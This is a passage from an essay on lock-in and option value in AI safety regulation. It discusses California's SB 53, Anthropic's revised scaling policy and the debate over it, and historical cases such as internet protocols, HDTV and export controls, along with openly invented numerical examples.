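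The law does preserve one piece of the older approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's policy no longer lists, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic meets these requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework in December 2025 and praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The burden of this small lock-in is an extra document. The public may be better off because the statute kept the nuclear category, since Williams and Freund found no explanation for its removal from Anthropic's policy.

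SB 53 may also affect what companies are willing to promise. A large developer, which the law defines as one with revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, and it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The penalty is small for a company of that size, but a developer still has some reason to put only promises it can easily keep in the document that the Attorney General can enforce, and to leave the ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. Anthropic now has both kinds of document, although it says it split them to keep its own policy focused on the most severe risks.

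### Was a secure internet ever on offer?

The California report cites early internet security as a missed chance. Its evidence from 1976 shows that experts knew computers were insecure. But the insecure network counts as an avoidable error only if a safer design was also available and practical for its builders.

Parts of such a design existed. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up an encrypted connection. From the 1970s, the US Defense Department's research agency paid for experimental devices that encrypted traffic on its network, and the government put some of them into service.

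These parts were far from a secure internet. Public-key calculations were slow on the computers of the time, special encryption equipment suited a military network better than a loose group of universities, and the US government restricted exports of strong encryption until the 1990s. Engineers did not publish IPsec, a general standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, until 1995.

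By then the easiest time to switch had passed. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, replaced its original protocol with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. One sponsor could order the change, and only a few hundred computers had to make it. In 1995 the internet had several million computers and no single owner. Users now had to be persuaded, one network at a time, to adopt a security standard that would have been fairly easy to impose in 1983.

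Better protocols would also have prevented less harm than the report's example suggests. Encrypting the traffic between computers would not have stopped the Morris program, which relied on software faults and weak passwords. Administrators could have chosen better passwords at any time, so that error was avoidable, but lock-in did not cause it.

The internet's history gives good support to Bommasani and colleagues' claim that a standard is much cheaper to change while few people depend on it. It gives little support to the claim that the government passed over a better design. On the present evidence, the insecure protocols are a case of second-degree path dependence. That classification would change if historians found a design from before 1983 that ordinary computers could have run at a modest cost, and that the Defense Department could have required when it ordered the move to TCP/IP.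 The department's own encryption experiments are the obvious place to look for one.

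## Can a regulator without hindsight avoid lock-in?

The engineers who built the early internet have a good excuse for its insecure protocols if nobody had a better design that ordinary computers could run. Lawmakers who write AI rules can offer the same excuse. They can't tell today whether capability thresholds, compute thresholds or something else will suit the models of 2030, so a bad choice looks like bad luck. If it is, calling it a mistake relies on hindsight.

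A critic can answer that a regulator doesn't need to know which rule is better, only that people will learn more over the next few years and that some rules will be easier to change than others. A regulator who knows both things and still picks a rule that is hard to change has made an error that was visible at the time. The critic would call this third-degree path dependence, even if nobody could have picked the right rule.

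### Power comes before knowledge

David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. Similarly, in Arthur's table, a subsidy for technology B costs far more once many people have chosen A.

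In a 1987 essay on technical standards, Paul David called public agencies "blind giants" because they have the most power over a new technology when they know the least about it. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, a chapter from about the same time, he explained that such an agency doesn't know what the rival systems will eventually be able to do or which features users will value most. An early standard can also discourage research on the alternatives, so the agency may never find out what it missed.

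David also saw a drawback in delay, because a standard can form without any official decision and turn out to be poor. Something similar happened with safety frameworks, which the large developers were already publishing when California made them compulsory.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they prove wrong. David similarly thought governments should try to keep markets from settling on one option too soon, and spend money on learning more instead of picking winners.

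Keeping the choice open helped the United States in high-definition television. Japan and the European Community chose analogue systems early. The United States ran a slow contest between rival designs, during which one entrant proposed a fully digital system in 1990. Europe gave up its analogue system in 1993, and the United States adopted a digital standard in 1996. American officials had not foreseen digital television any better than the Japanese had, but they had not yet committed to a system. They were also lucky that the digital proposal came in time.

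### The price of an irreversible decision

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state.

Suppose a dam is worth 50 and the valley it would flood is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or 80. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages is indifferent between them. A planner who can wait until the valley's value is known will build the dam if the valley is worth 20 and keep the valley if it is worth 80. That is worth 65 on average, or 15 more than building now, so waiting is better if it costs less than 15.

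The OECD calls this kind of gain quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more.

AI safety rules meet all three conditions to some degree. Anthropic, for instance, took less than two and a half years to discover that its first thresholds were hard to apply. But a law differs from a dam because lawmakers can choose how hard the law will be to reverse, so they can act now and still keep much of the option value.

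### An illustrative example

Suppose a legislature must choose between two frameworks for AI safety, each equally likely to be the better one. The law is worth 100 if it adopts the better framework and 40 if it adopts the worse one. The example and its figures are invented.

The legislature can write its chosen framework into a rigid law that would cost 80 to change, but changing it would gain only 60, so nobody does. Alternatively, it can write a flexible law, which costs 5 extra from the start and 10 to change. The extra 5 might pay for expert staff. It might also reflect developers' reluctance to spend heavily on complying with rules that may change, as David found that firms put off buying a machine when they expect a better one soon.

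| | The chosen framework proves right | It proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid law | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Flexible law | 95 | 85 | 90 |

The flexible law is worth 20 more on average, and the legislature can work this out without knowing which framework is right. The example ignores the harm that a wrong framework does before anyone corrects it.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two amounts that economists call "option value". A flexible law that nobody ever changed would be worth 65, so the ability to learn and change it adds 25, which corresponds to Arrow and Fisher's measure. The measure used in the investment literature subtracts the value lost by staying flexible, which leaves 20. The smaller figure is the one to use when choosing between the two laws.

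The legislature's advantage depends on the law being changed for good reasons. Suppose companies or a hostile government might use the law's flexibility to gut it, causing a loss of 60. If the chance of this is one in three, the expected loss is 20, which cancels the advantage. If the chance is higher, the rigid law is better, even though it locks in the wrong framework half the time.

The flexible law's value also depends on whether anyone uses the power to correct it. Let *q* be the chance that officials discover a wrong framework and replace it, and *p* the chance that someone guts the law. The flexible law is better when 25*q* is greater than 5 + 60*p*.

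| Chance that officials correct a wrong framework | Chance of gutting at which the flexible law loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 20% | 0% |

The hindsight objection therefore still applies in a weaker form. Lawmakers don't need to know which framework is right, but they need some idea of *p* and *q*. Past laws offer evidence on both, while nobody has evidence about the models of 2030.

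By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, choosing the rigid law is a third-degree error whenever lawmakers could have known that *p* was low enough and *q* high enough. A defender of the rigid law could also object that their definition requires someone to have known of an action with a greater net benefit, and nobody knows that about the flexible law. It is better only on average, since the rigid law is worth 100 and the flexible one 95 if the chosen framework proves right. But Liebowitz and Margolis classed lock-in as third-degree in Robin Cowan's model of technologies of unknown merit, where a planner can also do better only on average.

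### Trying more than one design

Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, examines how well such a planner can do. In his model, one technology is used in each period and improves with use. A buyer in a free market takes whichever technology looks best today, because the lessons from trying another would mostly benefit later buyers. A central authority can count those lessons as a benefit, so it may be worth trying a technology that looks worse. Cowan shows that the authority's whole sequence of choices has a higher expected value than the market's.

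Even with complete control, the authority can't be sure of avoiding the inferior technology. Cowan's simulations suggested that the more a technology improves with use, the sooner lock-in comes and the more likely the inferior one is to win. So a poor outcome doesn't prove that the authority chose badly, and to judge that we have to look at how it chose.

A public body can also lock in a technology while pursuing a sensible aim. Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate power stations largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed them for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, these light-water reactors had a large head start. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies. Even if it is, the Navy made no mistake about submarines, but nobody was responsible for how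 its choice affected power stations.

Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray suggest that cheaper ways of learning, such as computer simulation, make it affordable to keep alternative designs available for longer. Legislatures can do something similar by adopting different rules and comparing the results. American states have done little of this so far, since New York and Illinois largely followed California. Different rules also cost developers money, because they have to comply with all of them at once.

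### Waiting can be the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seems to favour postponing regulation until more is known, but in their example only development is irreversible. With AI, a law may be hard to repeal, and a catastrophe would be impossible to undo. If lawmakers restrict a technology that turns out to be safe, they lose some years of benefits, whereas the harm from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted may be permanent.

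The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster through misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because spreading it before learning whether it is safe could do more damage.

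Bommasani and colleagues, Leicht and the Carnegie report all favour disclosure and reporting rules, which would raise *q* in the example because they help officials discover that a framework is wrong. Option value is an argument against passing a detailed and rigid law early, and against waiting without arranging to learn anything.

### Should a safety commitment be easy to drop?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, which started a public argument about how flexible a commitment should be. Company policies involve the same trade-off as laws.

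Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a rigid commitment is "a double-edged sword". It makes the wrong action harder later if its makers foresaw the future correctly, and the right action harder if they didn't. A bad commitment can take safety staff away from more useful work, lead people to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and turn others against safety measures in general. Karnofsky concluded that the less confident a company is that it can describe a good commitment, the more it should worry about making one.

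He also doubts that voluntary commitments are as rigid as they look. He doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down much on its own because of such a policy. A company with little interest in safety would abandon the promise as soon as it became expensive. On this view, Anthropic's old policy had the drawbacks of a rigid rule but little of the protection.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that goals a company can drop are "weak precommitment devices". He pointed out that a voluntary promise is enforced only by people's anger when the company breaks it. Karnofsky had cited that anger as a problem with the old policy, but without it a promise does little. Karnofsky had also argued that governments find it easier to require what companies have already committed to. Mowshowitz replied that, if so, companies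 that commit to less will get weaker laws.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky are closer than this makes them sound. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, and says practically nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. He still wants the company to face a penalty for changing its mind, even if the change is correct. Karnofsky wants some friction too, though less than the year of work the rewrite took. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", he writes, without being hard to change every policy for any reason.

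Friction also helps in the example. Suppose changing the flexible law costs 30 instead of 10, and this stops anyone from gutting it. The law is then worth 80 on average, which is more than the rigid law. It is also worth more than the law that costs only 10 to change if the chance of gutting is above one in six. It is hard to find a cost that deters bad changes more than good ones. Requiring published reasons and an outside review may do this, because good reasons are easier to publish than bad ones.

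Estimating *p* from Anthropic's experience is harder because people disagree about whether the February rewrite corrected the policy or gutted it. Karnofsky counts it as a correction of design flaws, while Mowshowitz regards it as the end of an experiment in self-restraint. Parts of the new policy support each view. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that without fixed thresholds there may be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment triggers alarm. A flexible policy could then lose its force without anyone deciding to weaken it.

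Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit having been wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The company's current pause on general releases is too recent to settle the question.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, defended the old policy as a trial in which companies could test precise commitments before governments made them compulsory. It turned out that nobody could specify sensible thresholds years in advance. Thomas counts that as a partial success, because with a voluntary trial "you haven't locked yourself into silly regulation". This is a good argument from option value, since Anthropic's policy was far easier to change than a statute.

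But a trial takes time, and other options may close while it runs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in the same exchange that people had used Anthropic's firm-sounding promises to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If he is right, the trial kept one option open but let the chance for strict rules pass. Thomas replied that the policies had aimed to make such rules more likely, and partly blamed a change in political will for their failure to do so. Neither can show what governments would have done otherwise.

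### Do lawmakers use the means of correction?

Correcting a statute can't depend on its drafters' goodwill, but they can write means of correction into it. These help only if someone uses them, and the record on that is mixed.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, on business records, came up for renewal repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress renewed the power but banned that practice. The expiry date served its purpose by forcing a vote after new information had come to light.

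The federal assault weapons ban also had a sunset clause and expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Opponents of a law with an expiry date can end it by blocking a renewal vote instead of having to win a vote to repeal it. A sunset clause therefore makes a law easier to correct but also easier to gut. For AI safety rules, it would be safer to let particular thresholds expire while keeping the underlying duties, or to have a stricter default take effect if the legislature does nothing.

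A review duty obliges officials to reconsider a rule by a deadline. The US Department of Energy must set and update efficiency standards for household appliances, and the law forbids it to weaken existing standards. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had passed, some by more than a decade. The department made progress after states and environmental groups sued and obtained a court-enforceable timetable.

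Delay of that kind removes most of a flexible law's advantage. Suppose the law in the example lasts ten years, a wrong framework loses 6 a year, and officials take five years to replace it. The flexible law is then worth 75 on average instead of 90, and it loses its advantage if the chance that it is gutted is more than one in twelve.

Delegated updating lets an agency or a president change a rule without a new statute. American export controls on computers closely parallel a compute threshold. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The limit started at 2,000 million theoretical operations a second, and presidents raised it several times, to 190,000 million by 2002. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the measure of speed. Officials kept both the limit and the measure up to date, although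 Congress slowed them down by requiring a waiting period before each increase.

The US Treasury had a similar power and hardly used it. Banks must report cash transactions above an amount set by the Treasury. It kept that amount at $10,000 for half a century from 1972, while prices rose about sevenfold. Banks complained about the paperwork, but police and prosecutors valued the reports.

Both histories suggest that officials update a threshold when a well-organised group wants the change and no equally strong group resists it. Computer makers needed the export limit to rise because ordinary machines were about to cross it. AI developers will have the same reason to ask for a higher compute threshold. No company has a comparable interest in asking officials to count the computation that a model uses to answer questions, which the present thresholds leave out. So if lawmakers let officials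 update the thresholds, the officials will probably hear more requests to loosen them than to tighten them. Lawmakers could correct for this by letting outsiders sue over missed deadlines, as the states did over appliances, and by requiring stronger evidence for loosening a rule than for tightening it.

Not every part of a law needs such machinery. Suppose a duty to report serious incidents has only one chance in twenty of being the wrong approach. With the other figures unchanged, a rigid law is worth 97 on average and a flexible one 94.5, even if nobody guts it. Flexibility is worthwhile in the parts that lawmakers are most likely to get wrong, such as the numbers in a threshold and what it measures. The first official recommendations on those parts of SB 53 are due in January, and the California legislature's response will be the earliest direct evidence of whether the state corrects its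 AI rules.
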